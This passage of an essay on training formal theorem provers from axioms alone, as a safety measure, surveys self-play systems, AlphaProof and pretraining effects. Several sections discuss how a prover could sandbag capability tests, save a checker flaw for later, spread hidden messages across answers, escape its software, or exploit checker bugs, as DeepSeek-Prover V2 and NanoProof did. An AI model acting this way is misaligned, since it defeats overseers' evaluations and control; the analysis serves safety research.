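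People can also judge a system's work more reliably if the system knows nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. People test it on made-up cities, and it produces plausible designs with supporting arguments and statistics. If the AI has no model of people, the fact that a design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. But an AI that models people may have found a bad design that they happen to like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

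As an invented example, suppose that half of an AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the AI learns what reviewers like, and they start to approve 80% of the bad designs. The chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, although the AI's designs are no worse than before.

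The checker already provides most of the benefit for formal proofs, because they don't need a human reviewer. Keeping the prover ignorant of people adds something when it also produces things that people judge by eye, such as a control program or an explanation of how it works. In ARIA's plans, however, human judgement matters most for the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people must audit carefully. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search grows. World-modelling assistants help to write these, and those assistants need to know about people. Keeping the prover ignorant therefore doesn't make the specifications and assumptions easier to trust.

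Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors, such as accidentally reversing the sign of a system's goal. The result could be dreadful if the goal is about human preferences, but a prover with its reward reversed would presumably just avoid finding proofs. They argue that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a faulty system without that information is less likely to cause them.

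They go further and claim that modelling people is "very close" to manipulating them, in the sense that a small change to a design could turn one into the other. This seems too strong as a general rule. One reader gave the counterexample of a police force that uses a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve. The model contains some information about people, but it is far from being able to plan the perfect crime. The claim is more convincing for a powerful general system that already makes plans, because it could use information about people in those plans.

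### Wrong specifications and stolen provers

Even a perfect checker can fail to protect us if the specification doesn't mean what the people who wrote it intended. Rute's list includes ProverBench, a set of test problems published by DeepSeek, which contained theorems that were false or vacuously true. A theorem is vacuously true if its assumptions contradict each other, so that any conclusion follows. A safety theorem could have the same defect. If one of its assumptions were that electricity demand never exceeds 5 gigawatts and another were that demand sometimes reaches 6, a prover could "prove" that any controller is safe.

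The prover could do this without any intent to harm, since the contradiction might offer the easiest proof. Ignorance of people could even make the mistake harder to catch, because a prover trained from scratch would not know what the authors wanted and so could not warn them that the theorem looked wrong, as a system with that knowledge might.

It could still help find some of these errors, because looking for a contradiction among the assumptions is a purely formal task. Rute recommends using a strong AI this way to search for false and vacuous problems. Other errors show up only when the assumptions are compared with the world. For those, Dalrymple proposes run-time monitoring, which compares incoming data with the world model while the system operates and flags any mismatch.

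A proof checker doesn't protect against theft or misuse, because a thief controls both the prover and the specification. The checker would certify a weapon's control system just as it would a hospital's, as long as the proof was valid. In its April 2025 call, ARIA asked for strong security and a formal process for deciding when to release publications or model weights, or to give outsiders access.

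A prover trained from scratch would be less useful to a thief than a copy of a frontier model, because it couldn't write scam messages or propaganda. It could still be dangerous if used by someone who knew what to ask, because the skill that proves a program secure can also help find security flaws.

### Knowing when it is being tested

The other main argument for ignorance is that it limits situational awareness. Pretraining on internet data can teach a model how developers test AI systems, because researchers discuss their methods in detail online. The model could then behave well in tests and differently afterwards. A prover trained from scratch would have no concept of developers, tests or deployment.

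Even without this problem, tests give limited assurance. As Dalrymple describes it, an evaluation samples a model's answers to a finite set of questions and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the evaluators find nothing wrong, they still learn little about how the model would answer other questions. Situational awareness makes this worse, because a model that can tell it isn't being tested may behave differently.

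For proofs, the checker removes most of this danger. It applies the same rules to every proof during and after testing, so a prover gains nothing by being honest only during tests. A controller's safety proof likewise covers every starting condition that the world model allows, so the controller can't qualify by behaving well on a few test cases.

Situational awareness still matters when people draw conclusions from what a prover fails to do. Suppose developers give a prover 1,000 problems to measure its ability. If it understood the purpose, it could deliberately solve fewer than it was able to, and the checker could not detect this. The developers might then contain it less securely than its true ability required. They might also conclude that a conjecture was false because a seemingly thorough search had found no proof.

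Ignorance may also help indirectly with checker flaws. A prover that understood its situation could find a flaw during training and avoid using it until an important theorem came along. Without that understanding, it would have no reason to wait, so it would use the flaw as soon as doing so earned a reward, and its developers would have a chance to notice. Lean users caught DeepSeek-Prover V2's trick because the false proofs appeared in its benchmark results. This protection depends on somebody examining the proofs, and DeepSeek's own check had missed the trick.

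A prover could also behave differently after training without understanding anything about tests. If it trained on short theorems about arithmetic and was then given a very long one about a power grid, it might fail in unexpected ways. But these failures would be accidental, and a sound checker would reject any invalid proofs.

### What formal material gives away

All of this assumes that the prover stays ignorant. For pure mathematics, supporters of the idea have a strong argument that it would. Nothing in the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, indicates that planets, computers or people exist, and it is hard to see how even a brilliant mathematician could deduce our existence from them. In an online discussion of an AI that only proves theorems, one commenter asked whether anyone really expected it to derive the physical world from these axioms.

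Another participant replied that an AI needn't know much about people to break out of its software and infect a developer's machine. People struggle to secure computers even against other people, and developers have to inspect a system while they build it. This is a good objection to relying only on an AI's ignorance of people. It is weaker against a prover that also knows nothing about computers, although such a prover constantly interacts with one piece of software, its checker.

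Real formal material also reveals more about people than the axioms do. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. A library of theorems shows which questions interested mathematicians, and the names of its lemmas may contain English words or people's surnames. Computer code reveals more, so one participant in the online discussion suggested removing variable names and other clues before training on it.

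The checker's replies could be another source of information about people. Dalrymple wants the checker to return counterexamples or "informative error messages", so that an AI can keep trying until its work passes. Programmers write those messages for human readers. A prover would learn very little about psychology from them, but a strict developer could replace each message with a number.

The theorems that matter most for safety are harder to strip of information about people. A theorem about a power grid needs a world model of the grid, which may show when demand rises in the morning and falls at night. A prover that worked on hundreds of such theorems and remembered them all could gradually learn about the people who use the electricity. Developers could limit this by using a fresh copy of the prover for each theorem, which would also make it harder for the prover to spread a hidden message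 over many answers.

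## Training a prover from axioms and a checker alone

A prover trained without human text still needs theorems to practise on. It can get them through self-play, the method computers used to learn Go by playing against themselves. Theorem proving has no opponent, so one part of the system makes up conjectures, another tries to prove them, and a proof checker checks each attempted proof.

### The self-play loop

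This pseudocode is a simplified version of the loop in Minimo, the agent built by Poesia and colleagues:

```
model = network with random weights
repeat:
    examples = []
    conjectures = well-formed statements from model, with "hard" requested
    for each conjecture c:
        search for a proof of c, using model to rank the possible steps
        for each statement t proved along the way (perhaps c itself):
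            if the checker accepts the proof of t:
                difficulty = how unlikely model was to choose those steps
                add t, its proof and its difficulty to examples
    train model on examples, both to prove and to conjecture
```

The same network proposes conjectures and proves them. Its weights are random at first, so it would produce gibberish if it could choose any symbol. The surrounding program therefore limits it to symbols that can validly come next. After "0 +" the formula needs a number, so the network can choose 0 or n but not "=". This guarantees that every conjecture is well formed, though many will be false.

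The conjectures get harder without manual adjustment. A theorem counts as hard if the current network was unlikely to find its proof, so a given theorem becomes easier as the network improves. The network therefore has to move on to new conjectures to keep producing hard ones.

### One round in arithmetic

In the standard axioms for whole numbers, S(n) is the number after n, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two axioms define addition:

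n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

There is also a rule of induction. If a statement is true of 0, and is true of S(n) whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number.

Suppose the system conjectures that 0 + n = n for every n. This looks like the first axiom, but the 0 is on the other side, and the prover doesn't yet know that numbers can be added in either order. The search might go as follows:

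1. The prover tries the first axiom, which doesn't apply because the number on the right is n rather than 0.
2. It tries induction, which leaves two goals. One is 0 + 0 = 0. The other is 0 + S(n) = S(n), where the prover may assume that 0 + n = n.
3. The first axiom proves that 0 + 0 = 0.
4. The second axiom turns 0 + S(n) into S(0 + n).
5. The assumption turns S(0 + n) into S(n), which completes the proof.

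The checker accepts the proof, and the network trains on it. Suppose the network had given the four successful steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Its chance of choosing all four was their product, 0.01. If training raises the probabilities to 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the chance is about 0.2. The theorem is now much easier for the network, so a request for a hard conjecture should produce a different one, perhaps m + n = n + m.

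A failed attempt to prove m + n = n + m can still be useful. Induction on n leaves m + 0 = 0 + m as one of the goals, and the search might prove this before getting stuck on the rest. Minimo trains on such by-products as if they had been the original goal, a technique called hindsight relabelling. This matters most early in training, when the network fails at nearly everything it attempts and would otherwise have few successes to learn from.

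### What Minimo achieved

Minimo's network has 8.45 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover V2. Minimo looks for proofs using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial proofs and mostly explores the branches that the network rates as promising.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on theorems that people had written. The logic problems came from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, and 0 + n = n was among the arithmetic problems. Minimo solved more of them as it trained on its own conjectures, although the paper shows the success rates only in a graph. (The paper's text mentions 35 theorems from Kleene, but its appendix lists 30.)

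This is good evidence that a network can start with no mathematics and teach itself some that people care about, but the theorems are elementary. One of Kleene's is that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

### Successors that build a library

Mathematicians make progress by storing theorems and using them in later proofs. Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added this practice to Minimo's loop in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, using the same three domains. They count a theorem as useful if later proofs reuse it and it makes other proofs easier to find. They report that the system produced many useful theorems, but part of the evidence comes from using a language model to judge which ones looked useful.

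*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* includes a more direct test. Its agent works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". The agent keeps its formulas in a stack. At each step it either puts an axiom on top or applies the rule to the top two formulas. Proofs in this system are awkward to find, and even proving "A implies A" takes five steps.

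Each attempt lasts at most seven steps, enough to combine four axioms with three uses of modus ponens. To build longer proofs, the agent turns some of its theorems into lemmas, each of which it can add to the stack in one step. If every generation of the agent combined four lemmas from the generation before, a theorem in the sixth generation could depend on 4⁶ = 4,096 uses of axioms.

The agent chooses its lemmas by two criteria. It first discards any theorem that is only a special case of another. From the rest, it prefers those it has trouble proving again, because a stored lemma saves the most work there. If the agent has tried to prove a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates its chance of success as

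(m + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula gives 1/10 to a theorem that the prover failed to prove in eight attempts and 1/3 to one that it failed to prove in a single attempt, so one unlucky failure counts less than eight failures.

After six generations, the agent had a library of 38 lemmas and had discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including nine of the 30 problems from Kleene. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved about seven of the 30 at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is unfair because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the agent had a budget of about 8.6 million search steps. The authors don't claim that their method is generally better.

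GPT-5 solved more of the problems when its prompt included the agent's lemmas, so the lemmas were useful outside the agent's own search. They included some that people might not have thought to write down.

Still, these nine theorems of elementary logic are far simpler than a safety proof for a power grid. A truth table can settle any formula in propositional logic, and a formula with three variables needs only eight rows. The answers were known, but the problems were hard because the agent had to build proofs from so few axioms. The paper leaves testing the method on richer systems, such as set theory, to future work.

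### Why the loop can stall

In principle, self-play need never run out of theorems. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when a prover can keep learning new ones. They imagine a vast network of theorems, with a link between two theorems if any prover of the kind under study would have nearly the same chance of proving either. A conjecture generator explores by moving along the links. Their main condition is that, for every finite set A of theorems,

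κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

Here |∂A| is the number of links that lead out of A, deg(A) is the sum of the link counts of the theorems in A, and κ is a fixed positive number. If κ is 10, links to theorems outside A must make up at least a tenth of that sum. Under this condition, the prover never reaches a dead end. With some further assumptions about how well it learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

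But the new theorems may all be similar. A prover that can add could prove 17 + 25 = 42, then 18 + 25 = 43, and so on. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can already prove. Two provers might each know six theorems, but if the first prover's are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has more theorems within a few links. Chen and Li propose a generator that favours variety in this sense.

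They were responding to flaws in the conjectures that existing systems produced. Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated rather than deeper. STP, a self-play prover that starts from a pretrained language model, needed filters to remove inelegant conjectures. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) adds that STP's conjectures tended to cluster on particular topics, even when its starting theorems were varied.

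In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of decline over a long run. They started with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover V2 and gave it 3,323 Lean problems, mostly from human competitions and course material. For each problem the prover had not solved, a generator made up an easier, related one. The prover attempted every problem eight times. The generator's basic reward for a made-up problem was 1 − s, where s was the share of attempts that succeeded, so one success in eight could earn 7/8. The reward was zero if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%.

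When this was the only reward, the generator learned to write problems whose conclusions were long strings of alternatives joined by "or". Late in the run, over 80% of its problems had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion had become nearly ten times as long. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward, but practising on them barely helped the prover with the original ones.

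Bailey and colleagues then added a "Guide", a language model that scored each made-up problem for relevance and clarity. This prevented the decline in quality but made less difference to the prover. They projected that the prover would eventually solve 67.1% of the original problems, up from 65.5% without the Guide, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1%.

Showing the generator the unsolved problems mattered more. In a run with neither those problems nor the Guide, the generator still produced many difficult conjectures, but the prover did no better than one trained on only the original problems. All of these systems started from pretrained models, so the results are indirect evidence about a prover trained from scratch. I expect such a prover to have at least as much trouble, because its training would include no examples of what mathematicians find natural.

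The loop can also stall because of the prover. If the prover settles into one approach to each problem, it will solve a given problem either every time or never. The generator gets no reward in either case, so it stops learning. Bailey and colleagues saw this happen with one training method and avoided it with another.

### Steering the loop towards safety proofs

A safety proof for a power grid might need probability, real numbers and ways to bound how a system changes over time. Minimo's reward does not favour these concepts over any others, so a prover could keep earning rewards for hard theorems about whole numbers without developing the concepts needed for a theorem about voltages.

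Developers could supply the missing definitions, along with safety theorems for the prover to prove. Both are formal material, so the prover would still count as trained from scratch. The generator could then make up easier versions of each theorem. For example, if the theorem says that a controller keeps the voltage within limits for 50 steps, the generator might start with one step and then try five.

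The loop would also need a way to judge which conjectures are relevant without a language model. One test that Kasriel and colleagues use is whether a theorem makes other proofs easier to find, and this test could be applied to the safety theorems. Bailey and colleagues suggest training their Guide on which made-up problems soon led to a solution of the original problem, and this signal also requires no human text.

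Both ideas work best when the prover already has a realistic chance of proving the target. Suppose a lemma raises the chance of proving a safety theorem from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ per attempt. That is a ten-billion-fold improvement, but the prover would still fail in any realistic number of attempts, so the loop would get no signal that the lemma had helped. People would have to supply intermediate targets.

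### What people still supply

The table lists the main inputs to four of these systems.

| Input | Minimo | Kasriel and colleagues | *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* | Bailey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Logic, arithmetic and group theory | The same three | Propositional logic | School and undergraduate mathematics in Lean |
| What makes a good theorem or conjecture | Provable, but hard for the current network | Also useful in other proofs | General, and hard to prove again | Solvable but hard, relevant and clear |
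| Problems from people used in training | None | None | None | 3,323 |
| Pretraining on human text | None | None | None | Yes |

Some of the human help these systems receive is easy to miss. Minimo's axioms come with hints about how to use them in a search. The propositional logic system uses hand-chosen values for the length of each attempt (seven steps) and the number of lemmas added to the library in each of the first five generations (20, 10, 5, 2 and 1). Bailey and colleagues read the generator's output during a long trial run, noted its faults, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them.

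Someone or something must also supply the measure of a good theorem. In *Learning the intrinsic value of theorems*, Vallander (2026) trained neural networks to estimate how valuable a theorem is, starting from axioms and randomly deduced theorems. He defined value as the ability to help prove "beautiful" theorems, so he first had to define beauty. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) instead uses a language model to develop measures of interest and compares them with measures that people wrote.

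Using a language model in this way brings human text back into the process, even if the prover never trains on that text. This matters little if the model only evaluates the finished system, as it does for Kasriel and colleagues. But a generator that trains on a language model's scores will gradually learn to produce what that model scores highly. It would probably learn about mathematical taste rather than human psychology, but this is still a mild version of the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in training an AI to satisfy human judges. A list of a prover's inputs should therefore include every model that scored its training data, as well as the data itself.

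## What provers lose without pretraining on human text

Minimo and its successors, which learned from axioms and a checker, have so far proved only elementary theorems. Provers built on large language models are far ahead. A common test is MiniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad and undergraduate problems written in formal languages, half of them reserved for final testing. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists scores for two of these provers, 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover.

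Pretraining probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the stronger provers are also much larger than Minimo, and they practised on many more problems with far more computing power. Human text also teaches a prover several things, some of which a prover trained from scratch could learn in other ways.

### What human text teaches a prover

Much of what a prover gets from human text is a sense of what to try. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, give a simple example from Metamath. The goal is to prove that 3 + 2 = 5, where 4 is defined as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. A sensible first step is the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Here A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but the rule gives no hint about B, which could be any expression at all. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1, and this leaves two easier goals:

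3 + 2 = 4 + 1

4 + 1 = 5

Polu and Sutskever turned to language models because they thought a program could hardly find such a term mechanically. A model trained on a lot of arithmetic has seen similar steps many times. A prover trained from scratch has to find 4 + 1 by trial and error, although training on its successes will make the same trick easier next time. Trial and error is manageable for small numbers, but much less promising for a proof that depends on an idea mathematicians took decades to find.

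Human text also helps with planning. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a language model turns an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover fills them. The system solved fewer problems without the informal proof. Removing the automated prover also lowered its score on MiniF2F's test problems by 9 percentage points.

More recent provers benefit from planning too. Kripner and Straka report that the larger version of BFS-Prover-V2 solved 86.1% of the MiniF2F problems by itself and 95.1% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner. The planner cut failures by nearly two thirds. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that language models are often better at high-level plans than at complete formal proofs. A prover trained from scratch could still plan by proposing intermediate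 lemmas, but it couldn't draw on plans from textbooks.

Programming skill seems less important for pure mathematics. Kripner and Straka gave their own prover, also called NanoProof, an extra 64 million tokens of Lean code and saw no improvement (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), even though a Lean proof has to compile like any other program. Code from GitHub did make up a third of the mathematical pretraining data that Polu and Sutskever used. Knowledge of code should matter more when the theorem is about a program.

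Finally, language models can translate informal problems into formal ones, which gives a prover something to practise on. AlphaProof relied heavily on this.

### How much of AlphaProof came from people

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind prover that works in Lean. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's olympiad and that a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, whereas the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

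AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play. The table shows where human material entered at each stage and the compute that Kripner and Straka report, in TPU-days. A TPU-day is the work that one of Google's AI chips does in a day.

| Stage | What happened | What came from people | TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | The network learned to predict text | The text | 10 |
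| Translation | A version of Gemini turned informal problems into Lean statements | About a million problems, and the text Gemini had learned from | 100,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | The prover tried to prove or disprove the statements and learned from its successes | Lean, its library and its tactics | 80,000 |
| Training during the test | The prover practised on variations of the problem it had to solve | The original problem | 500 per problem |

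According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the translation stage turned the million problems, which ranged from middle school to olympiad level, into about 80 million Lean statements. Researchers had tried the idea on a much smaller scale in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), where the whole experiment took 3,920 TPU-hours, most of them spent searching for proofs of the translated theorems.

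Many of AlphaProof's 80 million statements could be bad translations without doing much harm. If the translator drops a condition and the statement becomes false, the prover can practise by disproving it. A safety specification, however, has to be translated correctly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* lists the faults that remain hard to remove from machine translations, including changes of meaning and vacuously true statements.

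People and language models also helped AlphaProof during the olympiad. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer, such as every pair of numbers with a certain property, and the prover needed a candidate answer before it could start. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidates, which included the right one for every problem of this kind. This account comes from the team's paper in *Nature*, which a reader quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread opened by Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team.

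A prover trained from scratch could still use most of this. It is allowed to learn from formal statements, including AlphaProof's 80 million translations, even though a language model wrote them. Developers could replace the names in these statements with random strings and then train a new network on them. This would help a great deal because machine-checkable statements and proofs are still scarce (*MathForm*, 2026).

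The strict rule forbids the base training, which took only 10 of the roughly 302,000 TPU-days in Kripner and Straka's total (including training during the test for 244 problems). But a stage that uses little compute can still be essential. For example, the prover NanoProof, modelled on AlphaProof, learned first from 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then from 258,000 steps of human-written proofs in mathlib, before practising by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 translated problems. Kripner and Straka consider the early stages necessary because writing valid and varied tactics is itself difficult.

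NanoProof chooses from 50,441 tokens. A network that chose at random would write a particular five-token tactic about three times in 10²⁴ attempts. Even if a million different tactics would work, its chance of writing one of them would be about three in 10¹⁸. In practice, it would never find a proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Minimo avoids this problem because the surrounding program lets it choose only valid symbols. Something similar should be possible for Lean, but it would take more work because Lean's syntax is much richer and users can extend it.

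Kripner and Straka describe NanoProof as trained "from scratch", meaning that they started with random weights rather than an existing model. It still learned from human text, so it wouldn't satisfy the strict proposal. Like DeepSeek-Prover V2, it exploited a flaw, despite its narrow training. It found 12 false proofs that an older version of a tool for interacting with Lean accepted.

AlphaGeometry 2 is a more encouraging example for supporters of the strict proposal. Google DeepMind says that its language model was "based on Gemini" but trained from scratch on synthetic data, which suggests that it shared Gemini's design but not its pretraining. The system could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for its predecessor. It solved the 2024 problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

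Geometry is unusually well suited to this approach, though. The language model mainly suggests extra points to add to a diagram, and it works with a symbolic engine that people designed. A general prover for safety theorems would have to suggest many more kinds of object.

### Specialised provers and general models

Most specialised provers started out as general language models. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading ones as distilled from frontier models, meaning they learned partly from a stronger model's output. The larger version of DeepSeek-Prover V2 is a fine-tuned language model with 671 billion parameters. The next table lists the starting points of some other provers and their scores on MiniF2F's test problems, as Kripner and Straka report them.

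| Prover | Starting point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Random weights, then 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematical model | 72.95% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, larger version | A pretrained Qwen2.5 model | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | A large language model | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | A large language model | 99.6% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the provers also differed in how much computation they used and how many attempts they had at each problem. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining BFS-Prover's base model took about 7.6 × 10¹¹ units of computation, 2,000 times the 3.8 × 10⁸ for everything they did with NanoProof. With 2,000 times the computation, NanoProof might score much higher, or it might level off.

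Breen and colleagues instead asked whether a general model could prove theorems without any special training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, tools to look at the current goal in Lean, search mathlib, edit its proof and see Lean's error messages. They called the resulting system Ax-Prover and compared it with two specialised provers and with Sonnet 4 without the tools.

| Problems | Ax-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover V2 | Kimina-Prover | Sonnet 4 without tools |
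|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 competition problems | 51% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| 100 problems in abstract algebra | 64% | 24% | 13% | 8% |
| 134 problems in quantum theory | 96% | 61% | 57% | 40% |

The first and last columns show results for the same underlying model, Sonnet 4. On the competition problems, the tools raised its score from 5% to 51%. Sonnet 4 evidently had useful mathematical knowledge, but it could seldom write a complete Lean proof without feedback. A prover trained from scratch would get this kind of feedback throughout training.

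The comparison with the specialised provers is less fair because on most problems they had one chance to write a whole proof, while Ax-Prover could revise its work with up to 200 calls to the model. Ax-Prover also cost more, at about $4,000 for 1,000 problems, compared with $300 for DeepSeek-Prover V2.

The specialised provers got more attempts on PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover V2 solved 47 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while Ax-Prover, now using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 92. Seed-Prover solved 329 and Hilbert, which combines general models with a specialised prover, solved 462, but both used much more computation than Ax-Prover. In late 2025, specialised systems that used a lot of computation still led on competition mathematics, but a general model with good tools adapted better to unfamiliar subjects.

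Breen and colleagues attribute this to what the specialised provers had been trained on. Mathlib has no definitions for many ideas in quantum theory, so each problem file supplied its own. DeepSeek-Prover V2 misinterpreted one of them, even though the definition was in the file. It also used a lemma name that mathlib had deprecated, because it had been trained on an older version of the library. A prover trained from scratch on a fixed library could easily have both problems. Developers could reduce both by changing definitions and names often during training, so that the prover learns to use the ones each problem supplies.

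By October 2026, general models were considerably stronger. *AIProver* (2026) tests how well systems translate research mathematics into Lean. Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, a small specialised translator, wrote code that compiled 58.9% of the time, but only 4.9% of its results also passed a check on their meaning, even when gaps in the proofs were allowed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed both checks 23.1% of the time. Its score rose to 41.9% inside Claude Code, which lets a model edit files and run programs, and to 79.8% in the best of the more elaborate setups. All the successful results in these two setups had complete proofs.

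These tasks begin with mathematics in ordinary language, so a prover trained from scratch couldn't attempt them unless another system first wrote the formal statements. The results are therefore better evidence about how useful language models are for translation than about how useful they are for finding proofs. Every system in both comparisons began with pretraining, so neither comparison measures what a prover would lose without it.

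### Proving theorems without familiar names

A language model might prove 0 + n = n because it can reason from the axioms, or because it has seen the proof many times. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by changing the names.

Li used the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from the Peano axioms. Its 68 problems need only a few basic tactics and the theorems that come before them, all of which fit in the prompt. Li scrambled the names of the definitions, operations, axioms and theorems, so that a name like `add_comm` might become something like `q7_vXe`. The amount of scrambling depended on a noise level λ between 0 and 1. The program replaced each character with probability

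P = λ^2.5

and also inserted and deleted some characters. At λ = 0.4 it replaced about 10% of the characters, and at λ = 1 it replaced all of them. Five models attempted every problem five times at each of six noise levels.

All five models took longer to answer when the names were scrambled. Accuracy fell significantly for the two general models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It didn't fall significantly for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason at length before they answer, or for DeepSeek-Prover V2.

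"Significantly" has its statistical meaning here. If the names made no difference, differences as large as the ones Li observed would turn up by chance in about 0.01% of experiments for Sonnet 4.5 and about 9% for GPT-5. The 9% figure is too high to rule out chance, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was unaffected.

Some models can work without meaningful names, at least in elementary arithmetic, which is encouraging for developers who want to strip clues about people from formal material. The extra time suggests that names save work, perhaps by helping a model retrieve a memorized proof. Li also found that partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than fully scrambled ones, and suggests that the remaining clues misled the models. If so, developers who remove names should remove them completely.

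We can learn much less from the experiment about whether a prover needs pretraining, because all five models had already learned to write proofs by the time Li changed the names. The unfamiliar names may have made the task harder, but the models still had their earlier training. Lean's tactics also kept their usual names, so the models could use whatever they had learned about them.

Another limitation Li points out is that scrambling leaves the structure of arithmetic intact. A model could recognize ordinary addition and use what it remembered about it. The models' outputs contain no mention of this, but a model can use a resemblance without writing it down. To test how names affect learning, researchers would have to scramble them before training. They could then train one network on the original library and an identical one on the scrambled version.

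### From olympiad problems to verified software

Skill at competition problems may not carry over to safety proofs. AlphaProof's developers noted limitations in solving other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025). An olympiad problem usually has a short statement, relies on a few standard definitions and is solved with a clever trick. A proof about software has many routine steps that depend on a large collection of definitions specific to the project.

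*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tests a prover on one of the best-known examples, the proofs behind the operating system kernel seL4. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model pretrained for programming, and made two changes. They trained it on proofs together with reasoning in words, and they added more of the surrounding project to its prompt. On a sample of 105 theorems, the versions did as follows:

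| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| With training on reasoning | 24 |
| With more context | 6 |
| With both | 57 |

The two changes added 23 and 5 theorems when made separately but 56 when made together, twice the sum. This is probably because the model needed both to see the project's definitions and lemmas and to have learned how to use them.

The original model scored only 1 in 105, so general pretraining on code was not nearly enough. Pretraining may still have helped, because the other three versions also had it, and learning to reason in words presumably depended on it. A prover trained from scratch could still use the extra context, since definitions and lemmas are formal material, but it would need to replace the reasoning in words with something else, such as a longer search.

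In a larger test, the full system proved 341 theorems from seL4. Most of its proofs were about as long as the human originals but differed from them, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating proofs from its pretraining data.

General models can also work on security problems and on real software, as the conversion of zlib into Lean showed. A cryptography researcher used Ax-Prover to verify a recent result in two days on a laptop, and the work revealed a subtle gap in the informal argument. Ax-Prover was useful partly because it could discuss the problem in English, which a prover trained from scratch could not do.

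How much human text helps may also depend on the kind of safety proof. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 2 to x, and we want to prove that x never equals 7. A direct proof by induction fails because x = 5 satisfies the claim, but the next value would be 7. The proof works if we replace the claim with a stronger one, that x is always even. Programmers call such a claim an invariant. Finding it takes some insight, like choosing 4 + 1 in the Metamath example. A model has an advantage if it has read a lot of code, or a helpful comment in this program.

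Now consider a controller for a power grid. At each step it removes a tenth of the error in the voltage, while outside disturbances add up to 1 volt. If the error starts at no more than 10 volts, it will never exceed 10, because

0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10

The number 10 comes from solving 0.9b + 1 = b, which takes arithmetic but no knowledge of how people write programs. A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, so suitable limits are much harder to find, though numerical methods can do much of that work. I therefore expect a lack of human text to hurt a prover less on control systems like this one than on a large program full of its programmers' own conventions.

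### Comparing provers on equal terms

The closest thing to a direct test dates from 2020, when Polu and Sutskever compared versions of their Metamath prover GPT-f with and without pretraining. All the versions trained on the same library of about 38,000 human-written proofs, and the comparisons used the same search settings. Pretraining improved performance substantially. Mathematical material, from sources such as GitHub and the mathematics section of arXiv, helped more than general web text.

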